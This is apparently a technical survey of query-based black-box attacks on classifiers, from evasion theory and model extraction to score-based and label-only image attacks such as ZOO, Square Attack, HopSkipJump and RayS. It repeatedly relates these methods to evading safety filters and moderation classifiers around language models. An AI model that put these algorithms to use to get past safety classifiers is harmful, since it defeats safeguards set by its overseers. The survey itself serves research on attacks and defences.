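| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
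| Naive Bayes | 1,000 most common words | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 most common words | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |

No message needed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes, which is better than the guarantee of 2. But the search used tens or hundreds of thousands of queries to alter a few dozen words. Lowd and Meek had designed the algorithm for ease of proof and expected an attacker who knew about spam to need far fewer. The table also leaves out the 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% of runs against maximum entropy in which the attacker never found a first word that changed the label.

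### Filters with a convex side

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A solid disc is convex, unlike a ring. A flat boundary has a convex set on each side, but for many filters only one side is convex. For example, an anomaly detector may allow everything inside a sphere around normal traffic and block the rest. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to such filters.

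Suppose first that the blocked set is convex and the cost is again a weighted sum of changes. With two features, the inputs that cost at most $C$ form a diamond around the ideal input. With $d$ features, the shape has $2d$ corners, each of which differs from the ideal input in only one feature. The attacker queries the corners. If the filter blocks all of them, it also blocks everything between them because the blocked set is convex, so no input that costs $C$ or less can pass. If the filter allows a corner, the attacker has an input that passes at cost $C$.

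Either result narrows the range of possible minimal costs, and the attacker can use binary search on $C$. Because the aim is to get within a certain percentage of the minimum, the attacker tries the geometric mean of the current limits, $\sqrt{C^-C^+}$, where $C^-$ is the upper limit and $C^+$ the lower. The number of rounds is

$$
L=\left\lceil \log_2\frac{\log_2(C^-/C^+)}{\log_2(1+\varepsilon)}\right\rceil .
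$$

If the minimum lies between 1 and 1,024 and the attacker wants to come within 1% of it, 10 rounds are enough. With 1,000 features, that is at most $2{,}000\times 10=20{,}000$ queries. Nelson and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can guarantee success with fewer queries than the larger of $d$ and $L$, in this case 1,000.

The attacker never learns most of the boundary. Many different filters would have given the same responses to those 20,000 queries, and they may classify large parts of the input space differently. The attacker needs only one input that would pass all of these filters and is still close enough to what the attacker wants.

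If the allowed set is the convex one, testing corners no longer works, because the diamond can touch the allowed set along a side while every corner remains blocked. Nelson and colleagues instead used a method that takes random samples from the allowed set and repeatedly cuts away the part that cannot contain the allowed input closest to the diamond's center. The number of queries is polynomial, growing roughly as $d^5$, but for 1,000 features that is $10^{15}$ queries, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, which is too many to carry out.

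Better algorithms may exist, but they can improve only so much. *A Nearly Quadratic Lower Bound for Linear Optimization over Convex Bodies* (2026) proves a limit for a closely related task, minimising a linear function over a convex set with membership queries. Even randomised algorithms need nearly $d^2$ queries in the worst case, or about a million for 1,000 features. Earlier lower bounds for this task grew only in proportion to $d$.

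How the attacker measures distance from the ideal input can matter even more than the shape of the filter. Suppose the blocked set is convex and the attacker uses straight-line distance. The inputs at a given distance then form a sphere, which has no corners. Between any two tested directions, a thin cap of the sphere can extend into the allowed set, and ruling out all such caps takes exponentially many queries. By Nelson and colleagues' formula, getting within a factor of 2 of the minimum distance with 1,000 features can take at least $(4/3)^{499}$ queries, or about $10^{62}$. An attacker who accepts a distance up to about $\sqrt{1{,}000}\approx 32$ times the minimum can search just the original 2,000 directions.

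### Learning the whole boundary

Copying a convex filter is much harder than evading it. In *Learning convex bodies is hard* (2009), Luis Rademacher and Navin Goyal point out that anyone who has learned a convex set can also estimate its volume. A deterministic algorithm needs exponentially many membership queries to estimate the volume, so it needs at least as many to learn the set. The paper's own lower bound also covers learners who receive random samples from the set.

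The standard example of exponential difficulty is a filter that allows exactly one of the $2^n$ strings of $n$ binary digits. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) proves that identifying the string can take $2^n-1$ membership queries. The proof uses an imaginary opponent who has not yet chosen the string and answers "blocked" to every query while at least two candidates remain. Each answer eliminates at most one candidate. For $n=20$ the worst case is 1,048,575 queries, and for $n=100$ it is about $10^{30}$. The string contains only $n$ bits, but an expected "blocked" answer provides almost no information.

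A single good example can remove this difficulty. Suppose the rule is that a text belongs to a set if it has feature 2, lacks feature 4 and has feature 5. Lowd and Meek describe how an attacker with one text from the set can flip each feature in turn and note which flips change the label, which reveals the whole rule in $n$ queries. Angluin showed that learning rules of this kind without an example can take $2^n-1$ queries. Having a starting example, as the earlier calculations assumed, can therefore save more queries than the attacker goes on to make.

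Evasion can be exponentially hard as well. Lowd and Meek describe a filter that allows only two inputs, one that serves the attacker's purpose well and one that serves it poorly. An attacker who starts with the poor one can't infer from it where the good one is, and again has to try every possibility.

These filters are artificial, but cryptography gives a broader reason to expect hard cases. Angluin's later paper *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* shows that if RSA encryption is hard to invert, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn to predict all rules built from "and", "or" and "not", even with membership queries. The proof uses an encryption scheme that stays secure even when attackers can have messages of their choice decrypted. Bleichenbacher exploited a limited form of this access.

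Neural networks fall between linear filters and these worst cases. When they could see scores, Tramèr and colleagues copied small networks to more than 99.9% agreement using 5,410 queries on average. When they could see only labels, they used 20 times as many queries and reached 98.2% agreement on random inputs.

Other researchers have tried to recover the exact weights of ReLU networks from labels. Each unit in a ReLU network passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so the network is linear within each of many small regions and its boundary consists of flat pieces. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) describes an attack that collects points on these pieces, because they are the only points where labels reveal the network's exact output, which is zero. The attack needs a polynomial number of queries but exponential computing time, and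 the paper demonstrates it on networks with at most four units.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) presented the first method claimed to need only polynomially many queries and polynomial time. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputed this claim. To recover a unit's weights, the attacker may have to see it switch between zero and a positive value, but some units almost never switch, and observing a switch becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) cut the computing time by several orders of magnitude, but tested only fully connected networks and LeNet-5, a 1990s image classifier, all far smaller than the filters around current language models.

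The defender can also face an exponential search. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) considers a safeguard that stores $N$ earlier pieces of text and must check whether any combination of them, joined to a new request, completes something harmful. If the safeguard can only test one combination at a time and has no information about how the pieces are related, it needs $2^N$ tests in the worst case, or about a billion per new request when $N = 30$. Information about how the pieces fit together could greatly reduce this number.

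### Where language departs from the theory

Most of these assumptions fail for a filter that reads text. Text is discrete, so a binary search between a blocked request and an allowed one has no midpoint to query. Distance is also a poor guide to meaning. "Give this medicine to children" and "Never give this medicine to children" differ by one word and give opposite advice, while a translation can change every word and keep the meaning. In the theory, each changed feature counts against the attacker, but someone trying to get a harmful answer cares whether the altered request still gets that answer.

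The boundary is unlikely to be flat or convex. If a filter blocks parts of chemistry and parts of computer security but allows the subjects between them, its blocked set is not convex. An allowed set that surrounds a blocked region is also not convex, because a straight line between allowed points on opposite sides of the region passes through it.

The filter's neural network turns the text into a list of numbers, and the last step may well be a linear classifier. But the attacker can send only text, so they would have to find a text that produces the desired numbers. Nelson and colleagues call this inversion generally difficult, even for email filters, whose features are far simpler. They also warn that real attackers may receive noisy responses and know only some of the features.

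The lower bounds don't guarantee safety either. If a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible texts of 20 tokens, far too many to try. But an attacker would have to search them blindly only if the filter had as little structure as Angluin's single hidden string. Real filters treat similar texts in similar ways, their developers publish much of the policy, and many different texts may get past the same filter. The theorems help explain why probing takes few or many queries, but they can't be used to predict how many queries a particular text filter will withstand. The theory fits image classifiers better, because pixel values are almost continuous and small changes to them leave a picture looking the same. Much of the work on practical search algorithms has used images for this reason.

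## Attacks that use confidence scores

Image classifiers often return a score for every class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Suppose a photograph scores 0.80 for "dog" and 0.15 for "wolf", and after an attacker brightens a few pixels it scores 0.78 and 0.17. The label is still "dog", but the attacker can see from the scores that the change moved the picture towards the boundary between the two classes, and can keep that change and try another.

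Attackers track this progress with a single number, the margin. If $f_k(x)$ is the score of class $k$ for the image $x$, and $y$ is the correct class, the margin is

$$
L(x)=f_y(x)-\max_{k\neq y} f_k(x).
$$

*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) counts an attack as successful if it makes the margin negative within a fixed number of queries and without changing the image by more than a set amount. For a filter with a single harmfulness score, the margin is that score minus the blocking threshold. The attacker doesn't need to know the threshold to tell whether the margin is falling, because the threshold is constant. If the score falls from 0.65 to 0.61, for example, the margin falls by 0.04 whatever the threshold is.

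A targeted attack must make the model give a particular wrong label, which is harder than an untargeted attack, where any wrong label counts. Researchers have tested most of these methods with photographs from ImageNet, a public collection sorted into 1,000 classes, and often against Inception-v3, a neural network that classifies them.

### Measuring one coordinate at a time

The most direct method changes one coordinate (one colour value of one pixel) and records how the scores respond. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, combined the scores into a loss $F$, which falls as the attack gets closer to success, and estimated its slope at coordinate $i$ as

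$$
\hat g_i=\frac{F(x+he_i)-F(x-he_i)}{2h},
$$

where $e_i$ stands for a change in coordinate $i$ alone and $h$ was 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The list of all the slopes is the gradient, and moving against it lowers the loss fastest. A white-box attacker can calculate the gradient from the network's weights, but a black-box attacker pays two queries for every coordinate.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $224\times224\times3=150{,}528$ coordinates, so estimating one full gradient takes 301,056 queries, two for each coordinate. At 100 queries a second, that takes about 50 minutes. The attacker could instead compare every altered image with the same unaltered one, which takes 150,529 queries but gives less accurate slopes. For a linear classifier, one round of these measurements recovers the whole boundary, as the previous section described. A neural network's slopes change as the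 image changes, so the attacker has to measure them again after each step, and an attack can take hundreds of steps.

Chen and colleagues used fewer queries per step by updating the image before they had a full gradient. They measured 128 randomly chosen coordinates at a time, using 256 queries, and immediately changed those coordinates. An Inception-v3 image has 268,203 coordinates, but they searched over only 3,072 values by choosing a pattern of 32 by 32 pixels and stretching it over the image. This untargeted attack succeeded on 88.9% of 150 ImageNet photographs. The paper gives no query count, but its limit of 1,500 batches allows up to 384,000 queries per image.

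Their targeted example shows how many queries a hard case could take. They took a photograph of a bagel on which the untargeted attack had failed and tried to make Inception-v3 label it "grand piano", a class the network had given a probability of 0.0006%. They started with the small pattern and later enlarged it. The attack first succeeded at batch 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. The attack never succeeded when they searched the largest pattern from the start.

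### Estimating the gradient from random directions

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the coordinates together. They added random noise $u_i$ to the image, subtracted the same noise from it, and compared the two scores. With $m$ such pairs, the estimated gradient is

$$
\hat g=\frac{1}{2m\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl[F(x+\sigma u_i)-F(x-\sigma u_i)\bigr]\,u_i ,
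$$

where $F$ is now the probability of the class that the attacker wants, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. Each estimate costs $2m$ queries, whatever the size of the image. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per estimate. They then moved every coordinate a small step in the direction that the estimate indicated, while keeping each within 0.05 of its original value, or about 13 of the 255 brightness levels in a typical image file. For the price of one full gradient on a 224×224 image, an attacker could take about 6,000 of these steps.

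A simplified case shows why the method needs fewer queries. Suppose all 150,528 slopes have the same size and the attacker doesn't know their signs. With two queries on one coordinate, the attacker can learn which way to move it and improve the score by one unit. The attacker could instead move every coordinate by the same amount, each up or down at random. Roughly half of the changes help and half hurt, leaving an average imbalance of about $0.8\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx310$ units. If the score gets worse, the attacker reverses the step, so the same two queries gain about 310 units on average. This advantage depends on how the attacker measures the change. The random step moves no single coordinate further than before, but in straight-line distance it is 388 times as long.

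Estimates of this kind approximate the gradient poorly. *AutoZOOM* (2018), which improved on the attack of Chen and colleagues, derives an upper bound on the error of such estimates. With one random direction and a large image, the bound on the squared error is about four times the squared length of the gradient. Guessing that every slope is zero would give a squared error of exactly the squared length, so the bound does not guarantee that the estimate is better than that guess. The attack can still work because the estimate rarely points the wrong way. When the loss rises along a random direction, the attacker steps in the opposite direction, which lowers the loss if the step is small enough.

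With the scores of all classes visible, Ilyas and colleagues succeeded in 99.2% of targeted attacks on Inception-v3, with a median of 11,550 queries. Measuring a single full gradient for that network takes 536,406 queries, 46 times as many. *AutoZOOM* compares measurements along coordinates and random directions more directly, with both methods searching a pattern of the same reduced size. On 50 ImageNet photographs, the coordinate method needed 2.2 million queries on average and succeeded 76% of the time, while the random-direction method needed about 14,000 and succeeded every time.

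The size of the search space still matters. In the analysis that *AutoZOOM* uses, the number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of coordinates. When the researchers searched the full image instead of the smaller pattern, their attack did not succeed within 200,000 queries. Ilyas and colleagues did search the full image. They probably had more success because a limit on each coordinate allows a much larger change in straight-line distance.

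Newer attacks still use random directions. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) applies them inside an image generator, altering its internal representation of the picture instead of the pixels. The three most effective search methods reduced the average accuracy of 11 classifiers to 21–24% with 60 queries at each active step of the generator, and to 12–14% with 120 queries per step.

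### Keeping random changes that help

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, dispensed with gradients. Their attack on an image with a limit of $\varepsilon$ per coordinate works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raising or lowering each colour by $\varepsilon$ at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. Within it, set each colour to either $\varepsilon$ above or $\varepsilon$ below its original values, at random.
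3. Query the new image. Keep the square if the margin has fallen, and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

Each attempt uses one query. The first squares cover 5% of the picture, or about 50 by 50 pixels in a 224×224 image. Squares work well because these classifiers scan an image through small square windows, and a square patch completely fills more of those windows than a scattered or elongated patch of the same area. In a test on the image classifier ResNet-50, the full method needed 73 queries on average, compared with 401 when the researchers changed scattered pixels and chose each sign separately.

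The attack uses only the order of the margins, so the scores don't need to be well-calibrated probabilities. Random search also works on networks whose gradients are misleading. On one handwritten-digit classifier trained to resist attacks, a white-box attack with 100 restarts left 36.0% of the images correctly classified, while Square Attack left 2.4% using only scores. A developer who tests a classifier only with gradient-based attacks may therefore overestimate its resistance to outsiders.

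### Comparing the query counts

All the attacks in this table used Inception-v3 on ImageNet and had access to the scores for every class. The limits are for colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Images | Goal | Perturbation limit | Queries per image | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, from Chen and colleagues | 150 | Any wrong class | None fixed; average straight-line distance 1.20 | Not reported; at most about 384,000 | 88.9% |
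| ZOO, as run in *AutoZOOM* | 50 | Chosen class | None fixed | Mean 2,226,405 | 76% |
| Random directions, from *AutoZOOM* | 50 | Chosen class | None fixed | Mean 13,525 | 100% |
| Random directions, from Ilyas and colleagues | 1,000 | Chosen class | 0.05 per coordinate | Median 11,550 | 99.2% |
| Square Attack, from Andriushchenko and colleagues | 1,000 | Chosen class | 0.05 per coordinate | Median 2,859; mean 4,584 | 100% |
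| Square Attack, from Andriushchenko and colleagues | 1,000 | Any wrong class | 0.05 per coordinate | Median 24; mean 197 | 99.7% |

The two medians for targeted attacks under the 0.05 limit are the closest to a fair comparison, and they suggest that random search needed about a quarter as many queries. Comparing Square Attack's untargeted median of 24 with ZOO's 2.2 million would be misleading because the goal and the size of the permitted change both differ. Targeting a chosen class instead of any wrong one multiplied Square Attack's own median by more than 100. Altering every coordinate of an Inception-v3 image by 0.05 gives a straight-line distance of about 26, more than 20 times the average that Chen and colleagues reported for ZOO.

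Mean and median query counts also differ, because a few difficult images can take thousands of queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues computed both only from successful attacks, which can make a method that fails on difficult images look more efficient. When they reran an earlier attack after fixing an error in how its code prepared images, its failure rate on one network was 2.0%, compared with the 8.4% its developers had published. *BlackboxBench* (2023) compares 29 query-based attacks more evenly by running them on the same datasets and models.

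### What happens when the scores are coarser

If a service returns only the top class and its score, an attacker who wants a specific class usually cannot see that class's score. Ilyas and colleagues therefore started from a picture of the desired class and gradually made it resemble the original photograph, while keeping the desired class on top. The median number of queries rose from 11,550 to 49,624, and the success rate fell to 93.6%. In 2018, they used a version of this attack on Google's commercial image-recognition service and produced a picture of skiers that the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%.

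If a filter has only two classes and its scores are probabilities, hiding one of the scores conceals nothing. A filter that assigns a 91% probability to a request being harmful must assign a 9% probability to it being harmless.

Removing the score has a much larger effect. If a small change leaves the label the same, every difference in the formulas above is zero, and there is no basis for choosing which squares to keep in Square Attack. Ilyas and colleagues still succeeded in 90% of targeted attacks with only the top label, but they needed a median of 2.7 million queries, 234 times the 11,550 needed with full scores. At the 2018 prices of Clarifai, a company whose image filter returned a probability, 11,550 queries would have cost about $22 and 2.7 million about $6,500. Some attacks hardly need scores, though. On one of the three networks that Andriushchenko and colleagues tested, the median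 for untargeted attacks was a single query, so the opening stripes alone were often enough.

Rounding falls between these cases. If a classifier rounds scores to two decimals, changing one coordinate by 0.0001 will almost never alter the reported score, so the estimated slope will be zero. Rounding especially hinders the attack when the target starts with a tiny probability. In the bagel example, the score for "grand piano" would have appeared as 0.00 until it grew more than 800-fold. An attacker can respond with larger changes, which are more likely to move the rounded score. A two-decimal score can change at 100 points between 0 and 1, compared with one for a yes-or-no response, and the attacker can search for each point in turn as if it were a decision boundary.

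There is little experimental evidence on rounding. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) reports that reducing scores from 32 bits to 8, 4 or even 2 did not stop ZOO or AutoZOOM. The 2-bit result is surprising because, if scores were rounded to four evenly spaced values, ZOO's tiny changes to the input should almost always have left them unchanged. The result may therefore depend on how the researchers rounded the scores. Relying on rounding as a defence would be unwise, but one set of experiments doesn't show that it never increases the number of queries an attack needs.

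### Where callers can still see scores

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) notes that score-based attacks typically need fewer queries and succeed more often than attacks that use only the classifier's decisions. It also notes that some deployed classifiers must return scores. Separate moderation services, such as OpenAI's, are the clearest example. Open-weight filters can also return scores, and anyone who downloads one can query it without limits or charges.

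Anthropic's classifiers, by contrast, block without revealing a score, so an attacker can't use any of the methods in the table directly against them. Even with scores, the image results don't carry over easily to text, because an attacker can't change a word by 0.0001 as they can a pixel value.

Confidence scores can also reveal whether a conversation was in a classifier's training data. In *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026) assumed that an attacker could see the classifier's probabilities. Among conversations near the decision boundary, their attack correctly identified 19% of the user-distress examples used in training, and wrongly identified 5% of the conversations not used in training.

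## Attacks that see only the decision

An attacker who sees only the label usually learns nothing from a small change to the input, because the label stays the same. Useful feedback exists only near the decision boundary, where a tiny change can flip the label, as Chen and Gu (2020) point out in *RayS*.

Decision-based attacks, which many papers call hard-label attacks, reverse the usual search. The attacker starts with an image that already gets the desired result, however different it looks from the original, and moves it towards the original without losing that result. The starting image can be random noise if any wrong label will do, or a photograph from the target class if the attacker wants a specific label. Because the image is misclassified from the start, researchers usually report how close an attack gets to the original with a given number of queries.

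An attack on a filter can use any image that passes as its starting image. If the filter has only two labels, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same, because an image that is no longer "blocked" must be "allowed".

### The common blueprint

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, found that most of these attacks follow the same plan. Write $x$ for the original image, $y$ for its correct label, $C$ for the classifier and $\theta$ for a direction of change. The distance to the boundary in that direction is

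$$
g(\theta)=\min\Bigl\{\lambda>0:\ C\Bigl(x+\lambda\,\tfrac{\theta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}\Bigr)\neq y\Bigr\}.
$$

The attacker looks for the direction with the smallest $g(\theta)$ by repeating three phases:

1. Project to the boundary, by finding the point where the label switches along the current direction.
2. Choose a new direction, or a change to the old one, that might reach the boundary sooner.
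3. Choose a step, meaning how far to turn towards the new direction.

These phases rely on two subroutines. The first measures a distance, usually by binary search between the original and a misclassified image, which takes about 14 queries for a precision of one part in 10,000. The second uses one query to check whether the image at a given distance in a given direction is misclassified.

The distance to the boundary is useful to an attacker because it changes gradually with the direction of search, while the label changes only at the boundary. Suppose the boundary is flat and its nearest point is 10 units away. A direction 60 degrees off the shortest route reaches the boundary after 20 units, and one 59 degrees off reaches it after 19.4, an improvement the attacker can measure.

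Random directions are a poor place to start searching for the decision boundary. In a picture with 150,528 colour values, almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the shortest route to the boundary. If the boundary is flat, half of random directions never reach it, and the others typically reach it only after hundreds of times the shortest distance.

### A random walk along the boundary

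The first of these methods to work on ImageNet classifiers was the Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. Each round has up to two moves:

1. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original photograph, and query the result.
2. If the image is still misclassified, take a small step towards the original and query again. Keep the new image only if its label is still wrong.

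The attack adjusts the length of its steps according to how often they succeed. Near a flat stretch of boundary, about half of the sideways steps should stay on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the boundary probably curves within the length of a step, and the attack shortens the steps. The steps towards the original image also shrink as the altered image approaches it, and the attack ends when they are close to zero.

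On the image classifier ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack found changes about as small as those found by white-box attacks, which can calculate gradients. Its median squared change per colour value was $1.0\times10^{-7}$, compared with $0.75\times10^{-7}$ and $2.2\times10^{-7}$ for two white-box attacks. But it used an average of 1.2 million queries per image, across 20 images, when run until it could make no more progress. Brendel and colleagues note that it needs far fewer queries to find a change too small to see.

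The Boundary Attack also worked against defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. Distillation made the gradients vanish but left the decision boundary close to the original images. On networks that classify handwritten digits, the attack found changes of similar size with and without distillation.

### Estimating a slope from labels

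A random walk discards every failed step, although the failures also contain information about the boundary. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, instead estimated how the distance changes as the direction turns. Their attack, OPT, measures the distance along the current direction and along $n$ slightly different ones. If $r_i$ is a random change of direction and $d_i$ the distance measured after it, the update is

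$$
\delta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(g(\theta)-d_i\bigr)\,r_i .
$$

A change that shortens the distance by a lot gets a large positive weight, and a change that lengthens it gets a negative one.

Each $d_i$ needs its own binary search. The researchers used 20 random changes, so at 14 queries per search, one estimate takes 280 queries. On ResNet-50, OPT reached an average straight-line distance of 3.11 with about 237,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack reached 3.77 with about 261,000. OPT also took at most 30,000 queries to fool a classifier made of decision trees, which has no gradient even for a white-box attacker.

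Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, replaced most of the distance measurements with single checks. The attacker turns the direction by $r_i$ and queries the image at the old distance. If the classifier gets it wrong, the boundary is closer in the new direction and $z_i=1$. If the classifier gets it right, the boundary is further away and $z_i=-1$. The update becomes

$$
\delta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}z_i\,r_i .
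$$

This estimate is noisier because a sign leaves out the size of the change. A turn that shortens the distance by 5 units counts the same as one that shortens it by 0.01. But each direction takes only one query instead of a whole binary search.

A simplified calculation shows how much accuracy the attacker loses by using signs instead of exact distances. If the boundary is flat near the current point, the directions are random, and the number of directions $n$ is much smaller than the number of coordinates $d$, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true slope is about $\sqrt{n/d}$ with exact distances and $\sqrt{2n/(\pi d)}$ with signs. The attacker therefore needs $\pi/2\approx1.6$ times as many directions to reach the same accuracy with signs. Since each direction takes one query instead of 14, this requires about a ninth as many queries in total.

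Both estimates are poor in absolute terms, like the score-based ones. With Sign-OPT's 200 directions and 150,528 coordinates, the cosine between the estimate and the best direction is about 0.03, so the two are almost at right angles. Even so, after 30,000 queries per image on ResNet-50, Sign-OPT reached an average distance of 2.99, compared with 16.77 for OPT and 17.40 for the Boundary Attack. Cheng, Singh and colleagues also tried a more elaborate way of combining the signs, but it needed about as many queries.

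### HopSkipJump

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used the same average of signs, but they applied the random changes to an image at the boundary instead of to a direction. Each round of their attack, usually called HopSkipJump, goes as follows:

1. Use binary search between the current misclassified image and the original to find a point just on the misclassified side of the boundary.
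2. Add many small random changes to that point, query each result, and average the changes with their signs. The average estimates which way leads most directly into the misclassified region.
3. Move that way, halving the step until the new image is misclassified, and return to the first step.

The attack uses 100 random changes in the first round and increases the number in proportion to the square root of the round number, so round 16 uses 400. Later rounds get more queries because the estimate has to be more accurate when the image is close to the original.

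If the random changes are too large, they reach parts of the boundary that curve away, which biases the estimate. The binary search always stops slightly short of the boundary, so changes that are too small don't cross it and all get the same label. The researchers also subtract the average of the signs from each one, which reduces the noise when most of the images fall on one side.

They compared the attack with its two predecessors on a ResNet-50, using 100 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the median straight-line distance from the original, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

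| Goal | Attack | After 1,000 queries | After 5,000 | After 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| Any wrong label | OPT | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| Any wrong label | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Chosen label | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| Chosen label | OPT | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| Chosen label | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

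When HopSkipJump had to produce a chosen label, it needed 20,000 queries to get roughly as close to the original image as it got with 1,000 when any wrong label would do. The researchers suggest that the starting image partly explains this. They started from a random photograph of the chosen class, and a search that starts badly can get stuck where no small step improves the result. An attacker facing a filter might have the same problem if they start from a badly chosen picture that the filter allows.

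Cheng, Singh and colleagues compared Sign-OPT with HopSkipJump on two collections of small images. The two attacks used similar numbers of queries. HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first, but Sign-OPT sometimes ended closer to the original image.

### RayS

Chen and Gu designed RayS for attacks that limit how far each colour value may move, as Square Attack does. Under such a limit, the most effective changes usually move every value by the full amount, so RayS considers only directions in which each value goes up or down by the same amount. An image with $d$ colour values has $2^d$ such directions, too many to try them all, but the attacker no longer has to estimate a slope.

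The search starts with a direction that increases every pixel value. It then reverses the direction for one block of the image at a time, first the whole image, then halves, then quarters and so on. Large blocks save queries because neighbouring pixels tend to affect the classifier in similar ways. After each reversal, the attacker tests one image along the new direction, at the shortest distance found so far. If the classifier labels that image correctly, the new direction is no better and the attacker drops it after one query. The attacker runs a binary search for the new, shorter distance only if the classifier mislabels the image.

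With enough queries, the search reaches a direction that it can't improve by reversing any single value. A better direction may still exist, but finding it could require reversing several values at once. Debenedetti and colleagues found that RayS fails to reach very small changes for this reason, and that HopSkipJump overtakes it if the attacker can make many more queries.

RayS also exposed classifiers that only appeared robust. On several networks with published defences, accuracy was up to 28% lower under RayS than under a standard white-box attack.

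### Query counts on the same classifier

Debenedetti and colleagues ran all five attacks on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs and counted any wrong label as a success. They measured how many queries each attack needed to bring the median image within a fixed distance of the original. A straight-line distance of 10 corresponds to about 7 of the 255 brightness steps per colour value if the change is spread evenly.

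| Limit | Attack | Median queries | Share spent on single checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance of 10 | OPT | 9,731 | 2% |
| Straight-line distance of 10 | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 100% |
| Straight-line distance of 10 | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 77% |
| Straight-line distance of 10 | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 93% |
| 8/255 per colour value | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 92% |
| 8/255 per colour value | RayS | 328 | 36% |

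Sign-OPT used about 3.4 times fewer queries than OPT. The ninefold reduction predicted above applies only to estimating the slope, and Sign-OPT still measures distances when it chooses a step. RayS beat HopSkipJump by a factor of 11 under the limit RayS was designed for.

The Boundary Attack once used 1.2 million queries but needed only 4,555 in a later comparison, mostly because the target there, a distance of 10, was loose. Debenedetti and colleagues report that the original attack needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. Software and settings probably matter too. In experiments by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, the Boundary Attack was still at a median distance of 31.95 after 5,000 queries, more than three times the distance it reached after 4,555 queries in the later comparison. A two- or threefold difference between attacks in separate papers is therefore weak evidence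 that one algorithm is better.

The reductions save attackers time. In 2019, Google's image-recognition service accepted 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, 1.2 million queries take about 11 hours and 1,752 take about a minute. These totals count every query equally, though a filter would have flagged at least half of the queries in each row.

Hiding scores seems to protect an image classifier less than it once did. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues needed 234 times as many queries for a targeted attack when they could see only the top label as when they could see scores. RayS, which uses only the label, needed a median of 328 queries on ResNet-50. That is between four and five times the average of 73 that Square Attack needed on the same type of network using scores. This ratio is rough because the two tests had different limits, with the stricter one applied to RayS, but it is far below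 234.

Newer attacks still look for the direction with the shortest distance to the boundary, but try to use fewer queries. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions without measuring either distance precisely. The attacker tests both at the same trial distance, and if only one image is misclassified, the boundary is closer in that direction. The trial distance is an estimate of the median distance to the boundary, so half of all directions should cross the boundary within it. Two independent directions then give different labels half of the time, which is the highest rate any trial distance can achieve. The method beat four earlier attacks on six ImageNet classifiers.

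*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) speeds up the search for the best direction and reports using queries more efficiently than 13 earlier methods. One version also uses surrogate models to guide the search, so part of it needs no queries to the real system. The paper's tests include conventional image networks and a classifier based on CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. The 2023 counts are therefore better treated as upper limits on the queries a skilled attacker needs in the laboratory.

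### Real images change in whole steps

Laboratory classifiers accept any number between 0 and 1 as a colour value. An ordinary image file stores only 256 levels per colour, so the smallest change is 1/255, or about 0.004. Many steps in these attacks are much smaller, so they disappear when the attacker saves the picture.

HopSkipJump is the clearest example of how rounding pixel values to whole levels can defeat an attack. In its paper, the length of each random change is the current distance divided by the number of coordinates. At a distance of 10, that is $10/150{,}528\approx0.00007$, spread over the whole picture. If the attacker starts from a picture in whole levels, rounding removes all these changes, so every query sends the same file and gets the same label, which makes the estimate worthless.

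The attacker can use larger changes, but loses precision. RayS normally measures distances to within 0.001. With ordinary image files, it can measure them only to within 1/255, or one level, so it can't detect an improvement from 20.4 levels to 20.1. A new direction helps only if it shortens the distance by a full level, and the search can stop early because no single reversal shortens it that much. Debenedetti and colleagues think this is why a commercial image filter was much harder to evade than their laboratory models, and they encourage designers of future attacks to account for rounding.

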